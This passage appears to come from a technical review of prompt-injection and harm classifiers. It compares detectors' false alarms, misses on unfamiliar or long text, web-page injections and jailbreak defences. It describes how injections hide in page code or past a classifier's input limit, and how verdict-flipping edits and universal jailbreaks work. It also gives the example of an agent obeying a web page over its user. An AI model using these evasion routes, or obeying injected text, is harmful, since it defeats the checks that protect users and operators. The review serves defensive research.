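|---|---|---|
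| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| Clef-flash | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Kev-4B | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Jev | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| Span-02 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| d1 | 4.2% | 9.6% |

The checklist made d1, which was already fairly resistant, more vulnerable. With one of the other added texts, it raised DReX-Max's rate from 5.1% to 21.7%. The models using the checklist also saw each response in a separate request instead of comparing two, and part of the benefit may come from that separation, which a classifier that reads one message at a time already has. Averaging the answers could carry over to such a classifier, but an email filter usually has to flag a message if any one question finds a serious problem, and in that case it can't simply average them.

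Developers can also train the classifier on text that targets its own verdict, whereas 0DIN's bug-bounty examples taught its classifier to recognise attacks on a chatbot. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that retraining a yes/no judge on text targeting its verdict prevented failures seen in the original judge. That judge checked answers to maths problems, so the result is only indirect evidence for safety classifiers. Jacob and colleagues warn that models trained to resist injections remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them, and that detectors need regular retraining as attacks change.

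The last defence is to use a classifier that differs from the model it guards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a separate detector makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models, but doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail. As with a detector backed by limited permissions, the gain is largest when the classifier and the model fail on different attacks.

Lan and colleagues provide some evidence that different models fail on different texts. They used Jev to construct small edits and tried the same edits on Jev and five other decision models. A flipped answer counted only if two outside models still answered the edited text correctly. Across all tasks, at least one edit flipped 36.6% of Jev's correct answers, compared with 12.5% to 22.5% for the other models. On 50 texts where the models had to say whether an injection was present, the rates were 60.0% for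 Jev and 0.0% to 36.0% for the others.

Models with different makers or designs can still make the same mistakes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of early research, describes a study in which general models judged cases that Jev had confidently got wrong and repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time. Those were ordinary errors, not ones caused by attacks, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong. No study here measured how often the same attack fools both a safe/unsafe classifier and the model it protects, so a developer has to test the actual pair.

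## False alarms and disagreement about what counts as unsafe

A classifier can also misjudge text that nobody has tampered with. In most training sets, some words, such as "ignore", are far more common in attacks than in harmless text, so a classifier can reduce its training loss by treating those words as evidence of an attack. Researchers call this problem over-defense, and the first Prompt Guard's oversensitivity to "ignore" is an example.

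### Harmless sentences built from attack words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injection attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, then picked the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove words with no real connection to attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the rest from 1 to 5 for how often each appears in malicious prompts, and Li and Liu kept those that averaged above 3.

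GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, on topics such as everyday questions, programming and fiction. The model and human reviewers checked that none could work as an injection. All the sentences are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm.

The table compares the results with those on ordinary harmless texts and on attacks. The last two columns each average two datasets.

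| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

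Trigger words don't explain all of these false alarms, because the first three detectors also flagged about two-thirds or more of the ordinary harmless texts. The effect of trigger words is clearer with ProtectAI's detector, which flagged 14% of ordinary harmless texts, but 24% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three.

NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would score 100% on it. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI's 57% accuracy on this set as close to random guessing, but that comparison means little when every input is safe. Llama Guard 3 scored nearly 100% on NotInject but caught only 28% of the attacks it was tested on.

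### Training against the trigger words

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, an encoder of the same general type as Prompt Guard. It is now called PIGuard, a change that Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* attributes to licensing. Its training method, Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF), looks for trigger words in the trained model itself:

1. The developer trains the classifier in the ordinary way. Li and Liu used about 60,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections.
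2. The developer gives the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flags reveals a bias.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes 1,000 harmless sentences that contain random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens. A further check looks for any that turned out unsafe.
4. The developer adds these sentences to the training data and trains a new classifier from scratch.

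With MOF, false alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu continued training the existing model instead of starting again from scratch, false alarms fell only to 31.9%.

The method requires a second training run but doesn't slow the classifier down in use. Its effect on detection depends on how many sentences the developer adds. InjecGuard flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks with 500 added sentences, compared with 7.4% and 71.1% with 2,000. Adding sentences therefore works rather like raising the threshold, since it reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, so the reported result slightly overstates the method's performance.

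NotInject also suits MOF unusually well, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and MOF's extra training sentences, using the same instructions. On difficult harmless texts from PINT, a test set made by the security company Lakera, MOF reduced false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

InjecGuard's average across the three accuracies was 83.5%, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier open detector. That is a gain of about 20 percentage points, or 30.8% in relative terms. The conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the relative gain as 30.4%. GPT-4o averaged 85.5% but took almost eight seconds per text, compared with 15 milliseconds for InjecGuard.

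Meta's second version of Prompt Guard improved far more on this test. Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2* lists a false-alarm rate of 3.2% on NotInject, compared with 8.4% for PIGuard. PIGuard's figure comes with a warning that the test may overlap with its training data. Mozilla.ai probably used a subset of NotInject, because the two percentages together fit a sample of 95 sentences but not the full 339.

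### False alarms on prompts from elsewhere

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether extra harmless examples help with texts that don't resemble those examples. They trained an encoder that reached an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts. They then gave it 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and guardrails. Of these, 600 were written for the test and 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions.

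The encoder wrongly flagged 48.1% of the purpose-written prompts and 31.4% of the public ones. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless training examples similar to the purpose-written prompts. The false alarm rate fell to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts but only to 31.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of extra examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. A smaller encoder's false alarm rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%.

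A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because the encoder gave about a third of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms on the public prompts to 10%; the lowest rate Shire and Kim could reach averaged 22.6%.

Vocabulary contributed to the false alarms. A simpler detector based on word counts gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking. Sentence structure also mattered. The encoder flagged 59% of public prompts with instruction-like wording, such as a request to play a character, and 25% of the others.

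Shire and Kim selected these prompts because they are difficult, so the rates don't predict false alarms in ordinary traffic. The rates are more relevant to a company whose users often discuss security or write prompts for AI models. Extra training examples drawn from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test them. A developer could try the equivalent with false alarms collected from the product's own traffic.

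Harm classifiers also flag harmless requests that look harmful. According to Artificial Analysis, the XSTest prompts include 250 harmless requests with words often associated with unsafe ones. A question about how to kill a computer process would fit that description. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* gives Llama Guard 3 a false-alarm rate of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, another set of such requests.

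### A competitor's figures for Prompt Guard 2

*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports widely different results. It found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of harmless agent tasks and 98% of ToxicChat, and that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of about 0.06 on PINT. Addagada developed Semalith, a competing classifier with 184 million parameters, and offers it under an enterprise licence.

The 96% is the false-alarm rate on 208 harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a test set for agents. The 98% is the false-alarm rate on ToxicChat, not the share of all its messages that were flagged. ToxicChat's usual label is toxicity, so when an injection detector correctly flags a non-toxic jailbreak, it counts as a false alarm. But jailbreaks are too rare in that dataset to explain the 98%.

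Other results in the paper suggest that the model flagged nearly everything. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, it classified 704 of 1,234 items correctly, two more than if it had flagged every item.

Tests by others found much lower false alarm rates for Prompt Guard 2. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim measured 15.2% on their difficult set, and Mozilla.ai measured 3.2% on NotInject. A model that flags nearly everything could not have produced any of these rates. However, none of these tests used AgentHarm or ToxicChat, and Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, was comparing Prompt Guard 2 with a new detector.

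Addagada's numbers look more like those of the first Prompt Guard, which flagged 93% of one set of ordinary harmless prompts in Li and Liu's test. Meta presents version 2 as a new model and tells developers to switch to it. Addagada may have run the older version by mistake, or used a very low threshold, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Semalith's own score of zero false alarms on the 208 agent tasks is also doubtful. Addagada discloses 169 overlaps between those tasks and the training data. That is 0.22% of the 76,204 training examples, as Addagada reports, but the overlaps could cover most of the 208 test tasks.

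The F1 of 0.06 comes from an earlier round of development, and the paper's reference list describes PINT as not measured in that work. If every flag was right, an F1 of 0.06 would mean that Llama Guard 3 caught only about 3% of injections. Li and Liu, who also had a competing detector, found that Llama Guard 3 caught 16.9% of PINT's injections and flagged 4.8% of its harmless texts, which would give an F1 of about 0.28 on equal numbers of each. The 0.06 figure is unreliable, but Llama Guard 3 seems to miss most injections.

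Mozilla.ai's page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. Addagada shows why the label mapping matters. The Semalith model has 22 labels, 11 of them on financial topics, and the first tests counted every label except "benign" as a flag. A customer's question about resetting an online banking password could therefore count as a false alarm. Treating the financial labels as safe cut false alarms by 24% on average and raised F1 on ToxicChat by 10.5 points, with no change to the model.

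### Two questions under one label

Llama Guard 3 misses injections largely because Meta trained it to detect harmful content. A good harm classifier correctly passes the stranger's email about the sales figures and flags an open request for a cruel message, while a good injection detector correctly does the reverse.

Fomin's results show how far apart the two tasks are.

| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
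|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Meta didn't design Prompt Guard 2 to catch harmful requests, so the 63% it let through shouldn't count as misses. Its score of 37.3% on indirect injections is a weakness, although Meta aimed version 2 at explicit attacks. Semalith and Llama Guard 3 also differ in which kind of unsafe input they detect well. Semalith caught 99.5% of the injections in one public collection, while Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. Llama Guard 3 did better on harmful requests with a passage of context attached, catching 55% to Semalith's 18%.

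An application that needs both kinds of protection can run both classifiers and block a text if either one flags it. On Fomin's data, that would catch at least 97% of harmful requests and between 37% and 65% of indirect injections, depending on how much the two sets of flags overlap. The false-alarm rate would be between 3.0% and 3.4%. A buyer can't work out these rates from a single score for "unsafe" and has to check what counted as unsafe in each test.

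Researchers also disagree about what counts as an injection. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors on documents from BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, but left out added instructions such as a request to recommend a book. Biswas thinks a guard model is "arguably right to score low" on such instructions. By the usual definition they are still injections, because neither the operator nor the user gave them.

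Whether harmless instructions count as attacks can considerably affect detection rates. In Li and Liu's test, ProtectAI's detector caught 88.5% of the injections in PINT but only 8.7% of those in BIPIA. Some of that gap may come from harmless instructions that only some researchers would count as attacks. Biswas found that the detectors responded mainly to harmful wording and hardly at all to whether an instruction was embedded in a document.

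### Where people disagree

Classifiers for harmful content depend on a list of harms, and developers use different lists. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry group, while Microsoft's service has four. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, notes that many organisations still write their own definitions despite efforts to standardise them. Llama Guard 3 flagged all 100 requests involving copyrighted text in one test, while Semalith flagged 70. Addagada attributes the difference to Semalith having no copyright label.

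People applying the same definition also disagree. In an audit for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators judged the same 1,050 pairs of requests and responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. Their agreement was high by the usual measures, because most pairs were plainly harmless.

If a classifier copied the first annotator exactly and was scored against the second annotator's labels, it would raise at least 58 false alarms on 947 harmless pairs, a rate of at least 6.1%. A false-alarm target of 1% is therefore smaller than the difference between two careful people's labels, at least on material like this. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because fewer messages are borderline.

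The label also depends on whether annotators judge the request alone or the whole exchange. In the same study, the two labels often differed, mostly because a chatbot had answered a malicious request safely. If a user asks for the cruel message and the chatbot refuses, only the request is harmful.

The disagreement affects some of the most widely used datasets. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had new annotators relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. Their labels matched the originals on 72.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that always agreed with the new annotators would therefore have an accuracy of only 72.5% when measured against the original labels. Small differences between classifiers on that dataset are hard to interpret as a result, although the disagreement doesn't prove that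 the original labels were wrong.

Guard models disagree with each other too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had three of them judge the same answers from chatbots that look up documents. Overall they flagged similar shares, 14% for Llama Guard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

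$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 for the other two pairs. If ShieldGemma and WildGuard had flagged answers independently at their average rates, they would have agreed about 70% of the time. A kappa of 0.47 then means that they agreed on about 84% of answers, but that WildGuard flagged only about six in ten of the answers that ShieldGemma flagged.

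### What two labels leave out

Datasets usually record a single verdict even when opinion is divided. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a question about how much drug couriers earn, with an answer that states a typical range. Language models used as annotators split almost evenly on whether this exchange was safe. The BeaverTails dataset labels it "unsafe" and does not distinguish it from exchanges that everyone would call unsafe.

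Suppose ten people judge four messages, which get 10, 6, 4 and 0 unsafe votes. A majority vote labels the first two messages unsafe and the other two safe, so the middle two get opposite labels although they differ by only two votes. If a classifier flags the third message, a tester counts a false alarm, even though four of the ten people also called it unsafe.

The same simplification affects training, because cross-entropy with the majority label pushes the score for the second message towards 1. If the developer trains on the share of votes instead, the best score is 0.6. The score then estimates the share of people who would object, and each service can choose a threshold to suit its users.

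*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who label AI-generated images, criticises safety projects for treating disagreement as noise. That criticism seems right for borderline content, though some disagreement is noise, such as when an annotator misreads a message. An application still has to treat each text as either safe or unsafe, but developers lose less information if they keep the range of annotators' opinions in the data and reduce it to two outcomes only when choosing the threshold.

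### A middle category

Some developers add a third label to "safe" and "unsafe". *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, includes "Needs Caution", which was the majority verdict on 3,840 of 29,048 examples, or 13%. The researchers trained a permissive model that treats these examples as safe, so 52% of the dataset counts as unsafe. If a stricter service treated them as unsafe, that share would rise to 65%. Services that use Qwen3Guard can make the same choice about its "controversial" label.

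*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, records disagreement among three guard models. Each model judged every request or response, and the researchers sorted the combinations of verdicts into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, with disputed cases in the three middle levels. Disagreement among models is easy to collect, but it is only a rough substitute for disagreement among people, because models often share mistakes.

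A middle label is most useful when the application can do something other than allow or block, such as show a warning or send the content to a person for review. Otherwise, the developer still has to decide whether to block the middle group, although that decision is at least visible and easy to change. The label can also hide differences between problems, since a mildly offensive joke and a medical question whose risk depends on who is asking might both receive it.

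A third label doesn't help when a classifier is answering the wrong question, as a harm classifier does with the stranger's email.

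## Missed attacks in unfamiliar text

A classifier built for the right task can still miss an attack because the attack looks unlike those in its training data. This happens even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier, since people word attacks in many ways and any training set contains only some of those wordings.

### Why a test on familiar sources says little

Developers usually test a classifier on examples kept out of training, but these often come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they share formatting, subjects and style. If all the business emails are harmless and all the role-play prompts are jailbreaks, a classifier can score almost perfectly by recognising where a text came from.

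Fomin measured this effect on 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, most of which contained only malicious or only harmless texts. The classifiers were weighted sums of a language model's hidden states. Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides all the texts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this for each part. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training only on the others, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

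Six of the datasets came with their own test examples, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy.

| Dataset | Trained on other examples from it | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless texts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless texts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
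| Deepset (attacks and harmless texts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless texts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Every text in Mosscap is an attack, so the share of attacks missed rose from one in 200 to about one in five. The drop in AUROC may slightly exaggerate the problem, because Fomin pooled scores from separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ. On the other hand, leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin removed both collections of openly harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

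A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 89.1% of the time from the same hidden states. Fomin doesn't claim that clues about the source cause the whole gap, since removing 14 suspicious features barely changed the AUROC. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

### Which features carry over

Akinrele and Gowda compared four detectors that rely on different features of a text. The simplest used the frequency of words and word pairs. A second used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, from a model they left unchanged. The other two were encoders they fine-tuned, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained all four detectors on the same 694 texts from three public sources.

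The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over three random divisions of the training sources. LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAI's detector, had no extra training.

| Detector | Training sources | HarmBench requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
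| Sentence embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

The encoders did best on harmful requests from a new source, where the wording differed but the meaning was similar. In the third test, the harmless texts were NotInject's sentences full of attack words, and word frequencies worked better than the sentence embeddings and RoBERTa. Akinrele and Gowda think the attacks in that test have distinctive wording. DeBERTa's average of 60.0% is unreliable because the standard deviation across its three runs was 37 points.

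Hand-picked warning signs generalized poorly to unfamiliar text. When Akinrele and Gowda supplemented the word frequencies with flags for phrases typical of attacks, detection in the NotInject test fell from 54.5% to 4.7%, presumably because the harmless sentences contained similar phrases. A more elaborate set of rules checked for attempts to override or impersonate the developer's instructions. Combining these rules with RoBERTa raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 11.1% to 27.9% in the NotInject test, but only from 10.0% to 11.8% on Qualifire.

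With 694 training texts, these detectors had far fewer examples than commercial ones, so the low figures may partly reflect that. LLM Guard's results varied just as much, though. It was the best of the five on Qualifire and caught almost nothing in the NotInject test. (Its low score on HarmBench matters less, because it is an injection detector.)

### Hidden and visible instructions in web pages

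Most of those test texts are short prompts, but an agent that browses the web has to read whole pages full of menus, forms and comments. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built 14,719 such pages for Perplexity, which makes a browser with an AI agent. They based the pages on text from real websites and put injections into about half of them. Some injections were in parts of the page's code that visitors don't see, and others were in visible paragraphs, lists or tables. Pages with and without injections also contained harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields.

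The researchers fine-tuned a detector on 11,039 of the pages and compared it with existing models on the other 3,680. The false-alarm rates below are approximate, calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 22.1% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.4% | under 1% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 6% |
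| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 85.5% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 80.1% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 2% |

Reasoning removed most of Sonnet's false alarms but also made it miss more attacks. Sonnet refused to judge between 11% and 18% of the pages, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Sonnet took 23 to 36 seconds per page, compared with under a second for BrowseSafe. BrowseSafe is still large compared with Prompt Guard. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

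The researchers averaged more than 20 models' balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages passed. The average was 84.9% for openly worded instructions, 77.1% for instructions phrased as routine procedure and 74.6% for disguised ones. By type of attack, instructions in languages other than English were the hardest, at 76.0%, and attempts to extract the agent's own instructions were the easiest, at 85.0%.

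Models generally found hidden instructions more easily than visible ones, which can blend in with the text around them. An instruction to an AI is suspicious when it appears where no visitor would read it. Balanced accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with no harmless lookalikes to 81.2% on pages with three.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained their detector with parts of the data left out. The F1 was 0.905 in the ordinary test and 0.935 on websites that were absent from training. It fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 on injections in new places on the page. GPT-5 and Sonnet with reasoning scored about 0.86 on the full test without training on these pages. The comparison is rough because the test pages differ, but it suggests that a trained detector can lose its advantage over a large general model when injections appear in new places on the page.

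### The same page in several formats

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger test with 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the subject or layout of attacked pages. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website that Perplexity's agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

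Each page comes in four formats, because agents read pages in different ways: HTML, which is the page's code; Markdown, a simplified text version; an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements like those used by screen readers; and a screenshot. The researchers checked that the injection survived in all four.

They tested 16 existing models and their own text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained the detector on 29,500 of the pairs, with the usual penalty for wrong verdicts and a second penalty whenever an attacked page didn't score clearly higher than its clean copy. The table shows the share of attacks caught, calculated from the published accuracy, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

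| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% (1.4%) | 94% (7.4%) | 92% (5.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% (14.3%) | 97% (15.1%) | 96% (13.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% (21.0%) | 97% (21.2%) | 97% (19.1%) |
| Jev | 92% (13.7%) | 86% (12.2%) | 90% (12.1%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% (4.0%) | 77% (3.8%) | 77% (4.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (1.4%) | 16% (6.5%) | 14% (4.7%) |

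The strongest general models missed few attacks but flagged many clean pages, while Opus 5.5 missed many attacks but flagged few clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard best balanced the two kinds of error and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. At a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of around 1%, it caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but about 84% in Markdown and 83% in accessibility trees.

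BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection, and Fomin's results suggest that this advantage matters. Chen and colleagues didn't report a test that left an attack type or placement out of training, so the classifier's lead could be much smaller on unfamiliar pages.

The way the attacks were collected probably also inflates most of the detectors' scores. Pages from live websites entered the collection only if Perplexity's existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged them. Three general models, including GPT-5.5, then voted on which pages contained a real injection. An attack that all of these filters overlooked isn't in the collection, so it can't be counted as a miss.

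The format affected which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, detection of several subtler kinds of attack fell by about 14 to 16 points, while detection of direct orders to ignore previous instructions fell by only 4. Checking several formats can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection, although that rule must also add false alarms.

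Screenshots lowered F1 more for some models than for others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 fell from 83.2 in its best text format to 78.7, and GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 78.4 to 37.5. A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on screenshots, reached 93.3.

Chen and colleagues also recorded languages but compared detectors by format, so the 76.0% from the first study remains the clearest evidence on language. About 89% of the new injections are at least partly in English. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to treat that mismatch as a warning sign, which wouldn't help it catch an attack written in the page's own language. Jev's uneven accuracy across languages is another reason to test each language separately.

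All the general models received the same instructions, and different wording might have changed their results considerably. Fomin tested four prompts with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of indirect injections. Detection ranged from 11% to 93%, but the prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. The best usable prompt caught 46.0% of injections with 3.5% false alarms. The small classifier trained on the same model's hidden states caught 68.2% at about the same false alarm rate, even though its training data excluded the tested datasets.

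New attacks also keep appearing. Chen and colleagues had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal on live websites by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026. When attacks are dated, a developer can train a classifier on older ones and test it on newer ones, which is closer to what the classifier faces in use.

### Text beyond the input limit

A classifier can also miss an attack that comes after the point where its input is cut off. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists 14 public injection detectors, ten of which accept only 512 tokens at a time. For ten of the 14, the researchers followed the developers' documentation and cut off longer texts at the limit. Addagada's Semalith processes only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters.

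A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens of a 2,000-token email thread checks about a quarter of the text. It would miss a randomly placed injection about three times in four, and the application would still receive a confident "safe". If the classifier rejects the text instead, the application can at least detect the rejection. Jev rejected about 12% of the HTML pages in BrowseSafe++.

A longer input limit isn't always enough, because a model may accept a long text without using all of it well. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested small decision models on documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens, with the deciding evidence in different places. One model answered correctly 40% of the time when it scanned overlapping windows of 312 tokens, 7.8 percentage points more than when it used a single window of 2,048 tokens. The test didn't involve attacks,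 but a screening model could have the same weakness.

### What splitting costs

Splitting lets a classifier read everything, but it gives it more chances to be wrong. The usual rule, which BrowseSafe also follows, is to flag the whole document if any piece is flagged. If each of $N$ harmless pieces has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

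$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For 20 pieces and a 1% rate for each piece, this gives the 18% mentioned at the start. To keep the rate for whole documents at a target $\alpha$, the rate for each piece has to be $1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N}$.

| Pieces | Harmless documents flagged at 1% per piece | Rate per piece needed to flag 1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
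| 402 | 98% | 0.0025% |

The last row comes from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), in which a detector divided a 2,000-word document into 402 windows. When windows overlap this heavily, the detector tends to be right or wrong about many of them together, so the true figure is probably well below 98%. Errors cluster to a lesser degree in any document. An article about computer security may set off several false alarms, while most invoices set off none.

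Long documents need a strict threshold, which can miss most attacks. On Qualifire, RoBERTa caught 47.3% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, 30.8% at 5% and 10.0% at 1%. A document split into twenty pieces requires a rate of 0.05% per piece, at which RoBERTa would catch very few. A detector that ranks attacks above harmless text much more reliably misses fewer at a strict threshold. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* had an AUROC of 0.998 on 2,000-word documents, so most of its false alarms came from keeping the threshold at 0.5.

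*LongPIBench* (2026) found that detectors scanning documents in pieces generally missed more attacks as the pieces grew and raised more false alarms as the pieces shrank. No detector struck a good balance at any size. Developers can at least choose the threshold using whole documents. BrowseSafe-Guard takes the highest score from any 512-token window, and Chen and colleagues set its threshold on complete pages, separately for each format.

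### Instructions that are harmful only in context

Splitting can also separate an instruction from the text that shows what it means. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier may be able to detect some attacks only by reading two distant parts of a page together. They suggest a classifier that combines information from all the pieces, but leave it to future work.

As with the email about the sales figures, the necessary context is sometimes outside the document. A web page that asks customers to email their order number to the returns desk is ordinary. If the user wants to return a pair of shoes, the agent should probably follow the instruction, but if the user asked only for a summary of the page, an agent that sends the email is following the page instead of the user. The detectors in BrowseSafe++ received the page without the user's request, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

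Classifiers also often miss harmful requests that depend on an accompanying passage. Semalith detected 18% of such requests in HarmBench, but there were only 94 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Fomin's main classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, where each request stands alone, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, which includes requests with context.

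A developer can give the classifier more context, such as the user's request, the source of the text and the tools available to the agent. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard cannot accept a list of tools. Fomin's classifiers could, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, without training on that set. The one built on Qwen-3.5-2B received the same information and caught none.

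## How trained classifiers hold up when people try to get past them

Most of the tests so far used attacks written in advance. An attacker facing a real product can see what it blocks and keep changing the text until something gets through. Some of the most detailed evidence about such attackers comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers and published the results. These verdict-only classifiers stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

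In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that each get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous subject. An attack that works only occasionally is much less useful to someone without training, who would need correct answers at many steps and couldn't recognise a wrong one.

### From written rules to a score at every token

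The "constitution" is a list of written rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. A blog post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The developers turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
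2. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and imitates the style of known jailbreaks, and a model writes further attack attempts.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless texts and train the classifier on the whole collection.

When the rules change, the developers can generate new training data without labelling texts by hand. They still have to retrain the classifier, whereas a judge like gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy each time it assesses a text.

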